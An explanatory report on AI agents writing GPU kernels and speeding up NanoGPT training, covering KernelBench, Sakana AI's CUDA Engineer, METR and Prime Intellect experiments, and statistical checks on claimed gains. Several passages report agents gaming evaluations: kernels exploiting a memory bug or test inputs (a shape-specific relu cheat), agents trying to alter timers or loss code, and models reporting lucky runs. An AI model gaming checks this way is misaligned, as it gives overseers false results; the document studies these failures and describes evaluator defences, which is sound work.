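Anthropic reports a similar benefit. According to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026), Claude wrote almost all the kernels needed to run one of the company's models on a new AMD chip. Getting prompt processing to work took about three days, whereas such work had previously taken up to 12 months. The usual saving may be smaller, because 12 months is the top of a range and prompt processing is only part of running a model. But even a tenfold reduction in time would make it much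 easier for a laboratory to switch chips.

Google's newest results come from MaxKernel, a system that writes kernels for TPUs. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports an average speedup of 2.32 times over human-written versions of eight production kernels. The share of a workload's time that these kernels take is not public, but if it were 20%, the whole workload would take 11% less time.

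### KernelBench and its successors

Companies choose which kernels to report, so a fixed set of tasks gives a better picture of what models can do. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 250 tasks written in PyTorch. Of these, 100 are single operations, 100 are short chains of operations and 50 are whole networks. A model has to write a faster version of each, usually in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips. The main score, fast_p, is the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch.

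In early 2025 the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026). Ten rounds of feedback raised DeepSeek-R1's fast_1 score on the chains from 36% to 72%.

At least part of the leading models' apparent lead over PyTorch in 2026 came from how their kernels were tested. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average speedup of 1.43 times on the standard test, but 0.88 on a stricter one, meaning they were slower than PyTorch on average. The stricter test used TF32, a one-line PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication by rounding the inputs slightly, and checked the kernels on inputs that the model had not expected.

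| Tasks | Average speed relative to PyTorch | Correct | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.90 | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Short chains | 0.85 | 99.0% | 64.9% |
| Whole networks | 0.92 | 96.0% | 32.0% |

The fairer baseline mattered more than the new inputs. On chains of operations, the baseline change alone reduced the average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, because many kernels had gained their speed from the same TF32 mode. The new inputs mattered most for single operations, where cheating is easiest.

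The average of 0.88 understates how useful the kernels are, because anyone can keep PyTorch's version whenever it is faster, and GPT-5.5's kernels were faster on 53% of all tasks. The result also depends on the number format. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, and GPT-5.5's kernels still averaged 1.63 times its speed on the chains. However, Zhang and colleagues did not compare the kernels with PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically and would have been harder to beat on many tasks.

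Each model also had only five separate attempts per task, with no chance to run its code and fix it. Agents that can run and fix their code get better results. In a contest at the 2026 MLSys conference, participants had to beat FlashInfer, a library of tuned kernels for running language models. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a generated kernel that was 1.71 times as fast in the official evaluation. Another entry, *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), achieved speedups from 1.12 to 29.68 times on five kernels. Its agents produced slower kernels when they worked alone than when people selected reference code and interpreted the measurements for them.

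### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of kernel search came from Sakana AI, a Japanese startup. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) described an evolutionary search that translated the KernelBench tasks into CUDA and then made the code faster. The paper reported that the resulting code matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186. Their announcement also claimed speedups of 381 times for instance normalization and 147 times for multiplying triangular matrices.

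Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speedups. Within days Sakana apologized and said the search had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Before publication, Sakana had already discarded some results because the kernels reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The simplified code below shows how such reuse can work.

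```python
answer = reference(x)          # right answer, in the chip's memory
saved = answer.cpu()           # evaluator keeps a copy elsewhere
del answer                     # memory is free, but not erased

out = torch.empty(size)        # candidate is given the same memory
passed = close(out.cpu(), saved)   # True, with nothing computed
```

This can happen without any intent. A kernel that doesn't write its output would normally fail, but here it passes and is extremely fast, so selection favors it.

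In the revised paper of September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a new version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with loopholes. The lower figure fits the estimate of 10% to 100% that Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, gave Nikkei Asia after the correction, as Techmeme reported. On the researchers' own, stricter benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Gains were smaller for the backward pass, which computes the gradients needed for training. Some kernels also lost their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used.

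### Checks for a kernel evaluator

The sketch below combines the main checks that would prevent such results.

```python
def score(candidate, reference, baselines):
    ratios = []
    for x in hidden_inputs():                       # new values, both signs
        out, seconds = run_alone(candidate, x)      # new process, outside clock
        if not close(out, reference(x), tol=1e-3):  # reference runs afterwards
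            return 0
        best = min(run_alone(b, x)[1] for b in baselines)
        ratios.append(best / seconds)
    return geometric_mean(ratios)
```

Running the candidate in a new process, before the reference, would have stopped it from reusing memory, because the correct answer would not yet have been computed. The evaluator also has to block the candidate's access to the timer and wait for the chip to finish, since a kernel call can return before the work is done. It must check the output of the same run that it times, because a kernel could otherwise compute correctly during the test and skip the work during the timing.

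Testing kernels on new input values catches those that exploit the test data. KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, and `relu` leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a kernel that simply returns its input passes the test. GPT-5.5 wrote a `relu` kernel that did this whenever the input had the shape used in the test, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. The kernel computed `relu` correctly for other shapes, so testing those would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes and multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs caught most of the cheats.

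The numerical tolerance sets how far a kernel's output may be from the reference. With a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes if every correct value is smaller than 0.01, and some KernelBench tasks have very small outputs. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. But if the tolerance is too tight, the evaluator rejects correct kernels, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Zhang and colleagues used 10⁻³ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for BF16.

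A strong baseline is the fastest version that a user could easily get, including compiled code and tuned libraries. The hardware also limits how fast a kernel can run, and *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) uses this limit for scoring. For example, a `relu` on a billion 16-bit numbers has to move 4 billion bytes, which takes an H200 at least 0.8 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish in 0.01 milliseconds, it has not done the work. This calculation needs no test run and would have cast doubt on many of the largest claimed speedups, but it works only for inputs too large for the chip's cache. The evaluator should also run each kernel several times before timing it, so that startup costs do not distort the result. The FM Agent's evaluator uses 32 warm-up runs and 128 timed runs.

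Some cheats can get past all of these checks. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests, and found that four of the kernels exploited the test inputs. Removing those inputs from the prompt solved the problem. Such cheating is harder to prevent in a long search, because the model can learn something about the hidden tests from every score.

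## Speeding up a whole training run: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun measures how much a new kernel, optimizer or other change shortens a whole training run. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as fast as they can and may change almost any part of the program. People have competed since mid-2024 and have published the code of every record, so a researcher can start an agent from an old record and compare the agent's progress with that of people who started from the same point.

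### The contest and its record

On the main track, every entry runs on eight H100 chips and trains on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The clock stops when the validation loss reaches 3.28. Karpathy's early 2024 version of GPT-2 took the equivalent of 45 minutes to reach that loss, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The network may have at most 124 million active weights, according to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*. Large lookup tables can fit within this limit because any one token uses only a few of their rows.

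| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Fall 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

By April 2026 there had been 82 records. Most of those since early 2025 were small improvements, according to the list in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). Using 8-bit numbers in the output layer, along with two smaller changes, cut training time by 7.6%, a newer version of PyTorch cut it by 2.4%, and removing part of the first layer cut it by 0.5%. Three students in a Yale class report in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) that they set the May 2026 record by 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments. They added an adjustable gate to the attention layers, which let them drop 30 training steps.

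Gains this small are hard to time, because the same program runs at slightly different speeds on different machines. Contestants therefore rerun the previous record on their own machine and report how much faster their new program is. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but on the contestant's machine the old program took 86.74 seconds and the new one took 86.22. The organizers subtracted this 0.52-second difference from the official time, for a new record of 85.58 seconds.

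### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026 METR, with help from Claude Code, sorted the first 77 records by how obvious each idea was and where it came from. Together these records made training 31 times as fast. Ideas that contestants took directly from a paper or library account for a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted account for a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented account for a factor of 1.6. The three factors multiply to about 32 rather than 31 because of rounding.

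The first 20 records mostly brought the program up to date with published research. Only one introduced an invention, the Muon optimizer, which developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. From January 2025 on, a third of the records introduced inventions, such as a form of attention that works on pairs of attention heads. The early gains provide little evidence of how fast people can find new ideas, because other researchers had already done most of the work.

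Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. Each came from a company's own research system:

- Hiverge improved the communication between chips and the gates on connections that skip layers. By Brunborg's list, the time fell from 159.4 to 157.5 seconds, or 1.2%.
- Locus, from the company Intology, combined several operations of the loss calculation into one kernel.
- Aster improved how a kernel accesses memory.
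- Station raised the lowest step size in the schedule and began training on shorter texts. It also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR rated none of the four as deep, but most recent human records were not deep either, so four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. The records also don't include how much the agents cost, how often they failed or how much people guided them. Finding out would require running the agents under known conditions.

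### Reproducing known records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) was the first such test. It gave an agent the code of one record and asked it to match the time of the next. The 19 tasks ran from the original program to the 21st record, omitting a step that only upgraded PyTorch. The agent worked either without hints or with a description of the human improvement, given as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper. It could try 20 versions of the program.

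The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovered:

FSR = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_next)

If the old record is 200 seconds, the next record is 180 and the agent reaches 195, the agent has recovered 5 of the 20 seconds between the two records, or 25%.

Without hints, none of the four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. Hints helped, but the agents often failed to match the speedup even with a detailed description of it. Writing 20 separate versions of the starting program generally worked at least as well as building on earlier attempts, so these agents gained little from seeing their own results.

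The average is noisy because a small record counts as much as a large one. The 21st record saved only 3.5 seconds, so an error of one second in the agent's time changes the score on that task by 29 points. A more serious limit today is that the models date from early 2025, and newer ones were probably trained on text about these records. When METR started Claude Opus 4.7 from the 12th record, its notes referred to "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people found two records later. METR did not count those runs as evidence.

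### What one percent costs

In July 2026 METR compared the cost of speedups made by agents and by people. It first estimated what a 1% speedup costs when people do the work. Two of the most active contestants said that six of their records, with a combined speedup of 9.8%, had taken them about 142 hours, which is 14.5 hours per 1%. METR then had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, which gave 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates for the six records above were too low by a factor of 1.58, and correcting for that gives 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour this comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

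The true cost could easily be twice as high. One contestant also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours of direct work that the six records took on average. The estimate also leaves out people who tried and never set a record. Compute adds little to the human cost. Each of the two contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records, and one of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

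The price per 1% stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Economists often write the growth of a technology's efficiency A as

growth rate of A = R · A^(−β)

where R is research effort and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Here A doubled and the same effort still bought the same percentage, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Before the 19th record, 1% had cost only about $200, because contestants were mostly applying published ideas.

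With a price for human progress, METR can define an agent's expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same speedup. If an agent gains G(x) percent after spending x dollars, including the cost of its experiments, the horizon is the x at which

G(x) = x / 2,500.

Agents are more cost-effective than people below the horizon and less cost-effective above it. This assumes that agents progress quickly at first and then level off, as they have in earlier tests. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks all the fruit within reach, and running it again does not double the harvest because the remaining fruit is too high.

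METR started six models from the 78th record, which was 85.56 seconds. Each model had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR prevented them from changing the timer or the loss calculation and checked that every run began with an untrained network. It then timed the agents' best programs again, at least 40 times.

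The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared after the new timing. These two models had only been selecting lucky runs, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and the table shows the two best. The cost per 1% assumes that each run used its full $10,000.

| | Speedup | Part worth keeping | Expenditure horizon | Cost per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
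| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.9% | $3,300 | $6,700 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0.5% | $2,300 | $10,000 |
| People | – | – | – | $2,500 |

The "part worth keeping" comes from a review by the contest's maintainer, who would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training text, an improvement the model found by measuring how long each part of a step took. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mainly of the same few settings. The maintainer rejected some changes as too closely fitted to the target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of 3.28.

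Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If that holds for Opus 4.8, its model fees were $1,000 to $3,000, or at most $2,000 per 1% speedup, which is less than a person's wages. The agent was expensive because it ran many experiments on 32 chips, while people did most of their testing on one. A more efficient setup would make agents cheaper, but METR does not expect it to raise the largest speedup they reach.

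The horizon also depends strongly on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% speedup costs a person $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The speedup itself does not depend on any estimate of human effort. The best agent's speedup was about as large as that from one or two typical human records, but it cost as much as four. METR did not test people working together with agents, who might do much better than either alone.

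### The optimizer track

Prime Intellect's agents worked on a different track of the contest, where the network and data are fixed and contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, regardless of time, so an optimizer that takes twice as long per step is at no disadvantage.

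In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 spent two weeks in May searching for ways to train in fewer steps. They did about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 per run. Opus 4.7 reduced the step count to 2,930, which is 2.0% below the human record of 2,990, and GPT-5.5 reduced it to 2,950.

The agents had internet access and could read other contestants' pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. A critic on X, whose posts appear in Trendshift's *PrimeIntellect-ai/experiments-autonomous-speedrunning*, called the result misleading and argued that almost all of the improvement came from copying human records and open proposals. The critic also pointed out that Codex's instructions for its last session were to fetch four particular human proposals and start from them.

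Prime Intellect's account largely supports this. Opus built its final recipe around Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon from an open proposal, and found it only because a restart led it to look at the proposals again. In one phase, when every idea had to pass a novelty test, neither agent improved the baseline. Human contestants overtook the agents partway through, and the agents regained the lead only by building on the new human work.

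But copying cannot explain the last 60 steps, since no human record was that low. The agents got there by combining several people's methods and tuning the combination. People also build on each other's records. Doing this well is useful to a laboratory, and the result is evidence that agents could do it with supervision. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also when an agent broke the rules or got stuck. Opus often declared itself finished and waited for instructions. It spent about 22 hours waiting in the first session alone.

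### The same track without the internet

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. Each agent received eight H200 chips and the starting program, and was told that a better method existed. To claim a record, it had to train the network eight times on fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, and reach an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Luck alone would produce this about one time in a thousand.

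By this rule the starting program needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim was 2,600. The share of the gap that an agent closed is

share = (3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600).

Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, a reduction of 564 steps, or 17%. People had reduced the count by 690 steps, or 21%, so Fable 5's share is 564/690, or 81.7%. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the results for all models, and the table shows some of them.

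| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

The time limits differed because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. After one day, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps at that point, so Fable 5's early lead of 35 steps over Opus 5 could easily be chance. Its final lead of nearly 200 steps is less likely to be chance, but Fable 5 also had three times as long. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared all models at equal time, number of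 experiments or amount of generated text.

The human figure is also uncertain, because it came from an open proposal and Prime Intellect did not say that it had passed the stricter test. The starting program needed 3,250 steps under the contest's rules and 40 more under Prime Intellect's. If the human record also needed 40 more, Fable 5's share would be 564/650, or 87%.

Most models had similar good ideas, and the successful ideas all resembled published methods. The better models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline results on several seeds, removed parts of the recipe that no longer helped, and retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 saved 31 steps by retrying one rejected idea. It also found some pairs of changes that helped together, although each did harm alone. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful normalization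 because its code had a scaling bug.

### Why the results differ so much

NanoGPT-Bench, a test by Intology, seems to contradict Fable 5's result. According to Prime Intellect's summary, agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips, without internet access, and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Each agent could use about 520 GPU-hours, while Fable 5's best run had about 1,670 on somewhat better chips.

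Access to other people's work probably makes a large difference. In Prime Intellect's two experiments, GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps with the internet and 3,234 without it. On the August scale, it closed 49% of the gap with the internet and 8% without it. This comparison overstates the effect of the internet, because the May run was also much longer, had human help, and used different rules for accepting a result. But GPT-5.5's novel ideas failed, so it could hardly have reached 2,950 steps without the human proposals.

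Even without internet access, a model can use what it learned in training. Newer models may have been trained on more material about optimizers, including work from this contest, and Prime Intellect notes that the models have different knowledge cutoffs. This could explain some of the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. METR asked its models about records after the 78th, and none showed knowledge of any, so their small gains are better evidence of new work than Fable 5's large share.

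The tracks also reward different abilities. The optimizer track suits agents because they did well at combining known methods and adjusting many settings, which can be enough for a good result there. On the main track, many of the remaining gains came from new kernels, changes to the architecture or better communication between chips. Taking fewer steps doesn't help on that track if each step takes too much longer.

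Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain in METR's test was about 1.3 seconds. How that compares with the contest's progress from the same starting point also depends on the end date, so the table uses three.

| Endpoint | Record | Progress since the 78th record | Opus 4.8's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | 4.4 s | 29% |
| October 2026, before Brunborg | 39.9 s | 45.7 s | 2.8% |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 s | 78.9 s | 1.6% |

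The same work could therefore count as 29% or 1.6% of the contest's progress. A share of human progress means little unless we know how long people took to make that progress. METR's cost per 1% avoids this problem only as long as that cost stays fairly constant.

### The record of October 2026

On October 28, 2026, Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9. This saved 83%, while no record between early 2025 and April 2026 had saved more than 8%. The new program gives the network hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. Recording which token usually follows a given run takes little computation, and a network that receives this information has less to learn about common phrases.

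One idea cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. Doing that in steps of 1% would take about 178 steps, or about $440,000 of work at METR's price. That is more than the estimated $250,000 for all human work on the contest up to April 2026, so the idea was worth more than all that work, at least on the contest's own terms. METR had warned that its method works best where progress is smooth. An agent that makes many small improvements would look good by that method until someone had a much better idea.

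The new record also makes the main track harder to use as a test. A 1% gain on 6.7 seconds is only 0.07 seconds, so measuring it will take many more runs unless the timing noise has shrunk in proportion. Starting an agent from an older record avoids this, but only if the agent doesn't know about the hints. The optimizer track doesn't have this problem because its rules fix the network and the data, so contestants can't add such hints.

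## Checking whether a reported gain is real

The best score from a search usually overstates how good the program is, because some of the score is luck. When METR timed the agents' NanoGPT programs again, for example, two models' gains disappeared. Reported gains can also be wrong for other reasons. The table lists six checks in the order a person would normally do them.

| Check | Error it catches | How the error shows |
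|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new random seeds | A lucky run | New runs average worse than the reported score, often no better than the old program |
| Test on data the search never used | A fit to the validation data | The gain is much smaller on the new data |
| Tune the baseline equally | A weak baseline | The gap closes once the old program has its own best settings |
| Remove changes one at a time | Useless or harmful changes among the good ones | The score stays the same or improves without the change |
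| Test at larger scale | A gain that exists only in small models | The compute multiplier shrinks as the models grow |
| Search for earlier work | A known method presented as new | An older paper contains the same mechanism, perhaps under another name |

All six depend on a working evaluator. Repeating a run won't expose a kernel that skips its computation, as some of Sakana AI's did, because the kernel will be just as fast every time.

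### What luck alone produces

Suppose a search tries 700 changes and none of them has any effect. Every score is then the same true value plus independent noise, for example from the random starting weights. The search begins with one score for the original program and keeps every change that sets a new record. Among the first k scores, each is equally likely to be the best, so score number k is a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of changes kept is

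1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1,

which is the harmonic number of 701, minus one. The best score will lie about 3.1 standard deviations better than the average. About three of the six records come in the first 30 attempts and the other three in the remaining 670, so the log looks like a real search with diminishing returns.

Karpathy's two-day session kept about 20 of 700 changes. If none of the changes had any effect, luck would produce about 6 apparent gains on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so it would rarely produce 20. But real gains increase the expected number of false ones. After a large real gain, the score to beat is an ordinary one for the improved program instead of a lucky record, so changes without any effect can beat it easily. Two large real gains, evenly spaced, would raise the expected number of false ones from 6 to 15. The actual number was probably lower, because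 many changes make a program worse rather than having no effect.

The noise in a new run with a different seed is independent of the noise that contributed to the change's selection. If the change has no effect, its expected gain in the new run is zero, however good the first score was. The average has to exclude the first score, because that score was selected partly by luck.

If the candidates differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When the true effects have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, the share of the lead that survives a retest is on average

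s² / (s² + e²).

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a version of this formula on language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. When Hu and Tang scored the rewrites on only 16 items, the best one kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead on new items. The formula's predictions of this share were off by about 6 percentage points on average.

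Retesting can also change which method wins. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares evolutionary search with random search for finding extra reward signals in reinforcement learning. On three seeds per task, the best candidate from evolutionary search scored 0.707 and the best from random search scored 0.610. On ten fresh seeds, the scores of all three evolutionary finalists fell by 0.10 to 0.18, while those of all three random-search finalists rose. Random search then led by 0.632 to 0.596. The fresh seeds differed between the two groups, which may explain part of the reversal.

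### How many repeats a gain needs

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of the same program with different seeds. If the old and new programs each run n times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain d at the usual 5% significance level, each program needs about

n = 16 · (σ/d)²

runs. A gain of 2σ needs about 4 runs of each program, a gain of σ needs 16, and a gain of half σ needs 64. The small numbers should be slightly higher if σ is itself an estimate from those few runs.

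Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models with 1 billion weights three times on each of 25 datasets. On most tests, the accuracy for some datasets varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With that much noise on a single test, confirming a gain of 0.97 points, ASI-Arch's best over DeltaNet, would take 68 runs of each design. But ASI-Arch's figure was an average over 14 tests. If the noise on those tests were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.53 points, and five runs of each design would be enough.

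Even if a gain holds up when the code is rerun with new seeds, it may come from one lucky implementation rather than from the idea. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents write many separate programs for the same ideas on tasks that involve classifying rows of a table. The selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 points in one workflow and 0.80 in another, while fresh implementations of the same ideas beat it by 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks account for most of the difference. More seeds would have revealed little of it, because 69% to 83% of the programs had the same accuracy on all three seeds.

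New seeds are therefore enough for someone who only wants to use the code, but a claim that the idea works has to be tested with new implementations. Ning and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed budget, one seed per implementation is best unless writing a new implementation takes roughly ten times the resources of another training run.

### Data the search never used

If a search has fitted its validation data, repeating the evaluation with new seeds does not help, because every repeat has the same unfair advantage. The size of this advantage depends mostly on the number of items used for selection. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final score on the selection data exceeded accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. Loops that started from an already good instruction did worse. With 16 items, their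 reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on unused items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

This is much less of a problem with validation loss over millions of tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference in loss between two networks has a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens. Over 10 million independent tokens, the standard error of the average difference is 0.5/√10,000,000, or about 0.00016, far smaller than the gains that searches usually report. The true error is larger because tokens from the same document are not independent. Even so, a search on that much text is more likely to fit the kind of text than the particular sentences. For example, it may keep changes that help with web pages but not with code. The final test should therefore include new documents from the same source and documents from other sources.

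The unused data also stops being an independent check if a researcher uses it to choose between finalists, as happened with DiscoPOP. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. In complete runs, none of the stricter rules they tested for accepting a change beat keeping every change that improved the score. That favors a greedy search with a separate check at the end over a more cautious search.

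### Equal tuning for the baseline

An automatic search may give a new program hundreds of trials while the old one keeps its published settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by tuning 11 optimizers separately. Many earlier papers had compared their optimizer with AdamW at the step size from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the step size made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million weights, a gain equal to the whole speedup claimed in several of those papers.

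It is also unfair to compare two optimizers using the same settings for both. Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. When every optimizer was well tuned, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. This is hard to reconcile with OPTScientist's comparison, in which AdamW would have needed about five times as much computation to match Muon.

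A practical test is to run the same search on the old program for the same number of trials, changing only its settings. Any gain the new program still shows over this tuned version comes from the new mechanism. The two should also be compared only after training ends, because Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times while the learning rate was decaying. For the same reason, search loops that stop weak runs early may discard some that would have finished ahead.

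### Removing changes one at a time

A greedy search keeps changes that won by luck, and later changes build on them. To find the lucky changes, a researcher can retrain the final program without each change in turn, as Prime Intellect did. The results are harder to interpret when changes overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested well-known improvements to language models from 2012 to 2023. The gains measured separately multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9. Removing changes one at a time can instead understate their value. If two changes fix the same weakness, removing either one does no harm, but removing both loses the gain. The reduced program therefore needs its own test.

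Measuring small effects separately takes many runs. Suppose 20 changes together improve the score by 10σ, or half σ each, where σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs. A couple of runs are enough to confirm the total. But measuring each change takes 64 runs of the full program, plus 64 runs with that change removed, or about 1,300 runs for all 20. A more efficient design turns each change on in half of the runs, in a balanced pattern, so that every run provides information about all 20. About 130 runs are then enough, as long as the changes don't interact.

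Removing part of a system can also expose a shortcut. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a prompt to which an automatic search had added both useful rules and memorized answers. Without the answers, the prompt kept 57% of its gain on new tasks. The test had only 100 tasks, so the loss of the other 43% could be noise.

### When the value of a change depends on scale

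A compute multiplier can grow or shrink with the amount of computation. In the loss curve from the first section, L = E + k · C^(−α), suppose a new method has a larger exponent α than the old one and the same E. Setting the losses equal shows that the multiplier is

m = constant · C^(1 − α_old/α_new).

With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, chosen for illustration, m grows as C^0.2. A five-minute run on an H100 performs roughly 10^17 operations, and some of the larger training runs of 2023 used about 10^22, so m grows tenfold over that range. A greedy search would discard a method with m = 0.8 after the five-minute run because it needs 25% more computation than the old method, even though it would be eight times as efficient as the old method in the large run.

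Gundlach and colleagues found that most past progress came from a few innovations whose benefit grew with scale. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of training text adds a factor of 3.7. Together, the two innovations account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes they tested, such as newer activation functions, gave less than a factor of two, and their benefit hardly depended on scale.

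The figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, and over such a long extrapolation, small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the result. Few people have studied how to tune large LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The conclusion that two innovations dominate is more robust, and still held when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

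Gains can also shrink with scale. The best optimizers in the tests by Wen and colleagues were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Larger runs can reveal this, but they don't reveal which rejected designs would have worked at a larger size, because nobody scales up a design that failed the small test. A search for important new architectures should therefore try some of its rejected designs at a second size, especially those that use an unusual mechanism and fell only slightly short.

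Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun work mainly on a small model. According to Gundlach's follow-up, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, the contest's gains are similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, though slightly larger in the small model. None of the changes clearly becomes much more valuable with scale. Changes that do so may be rare, or the contest may filter them out.

### Whether small runs pick the right method

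The best evidence on proxy runs comes from studies of how to choose training data. Magnusson and colleagues compared every pair of their 25 datasets. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that produced the better model at 150 million weights also did so at 1 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that the losses of models with 57 million weights closely tracked those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation.

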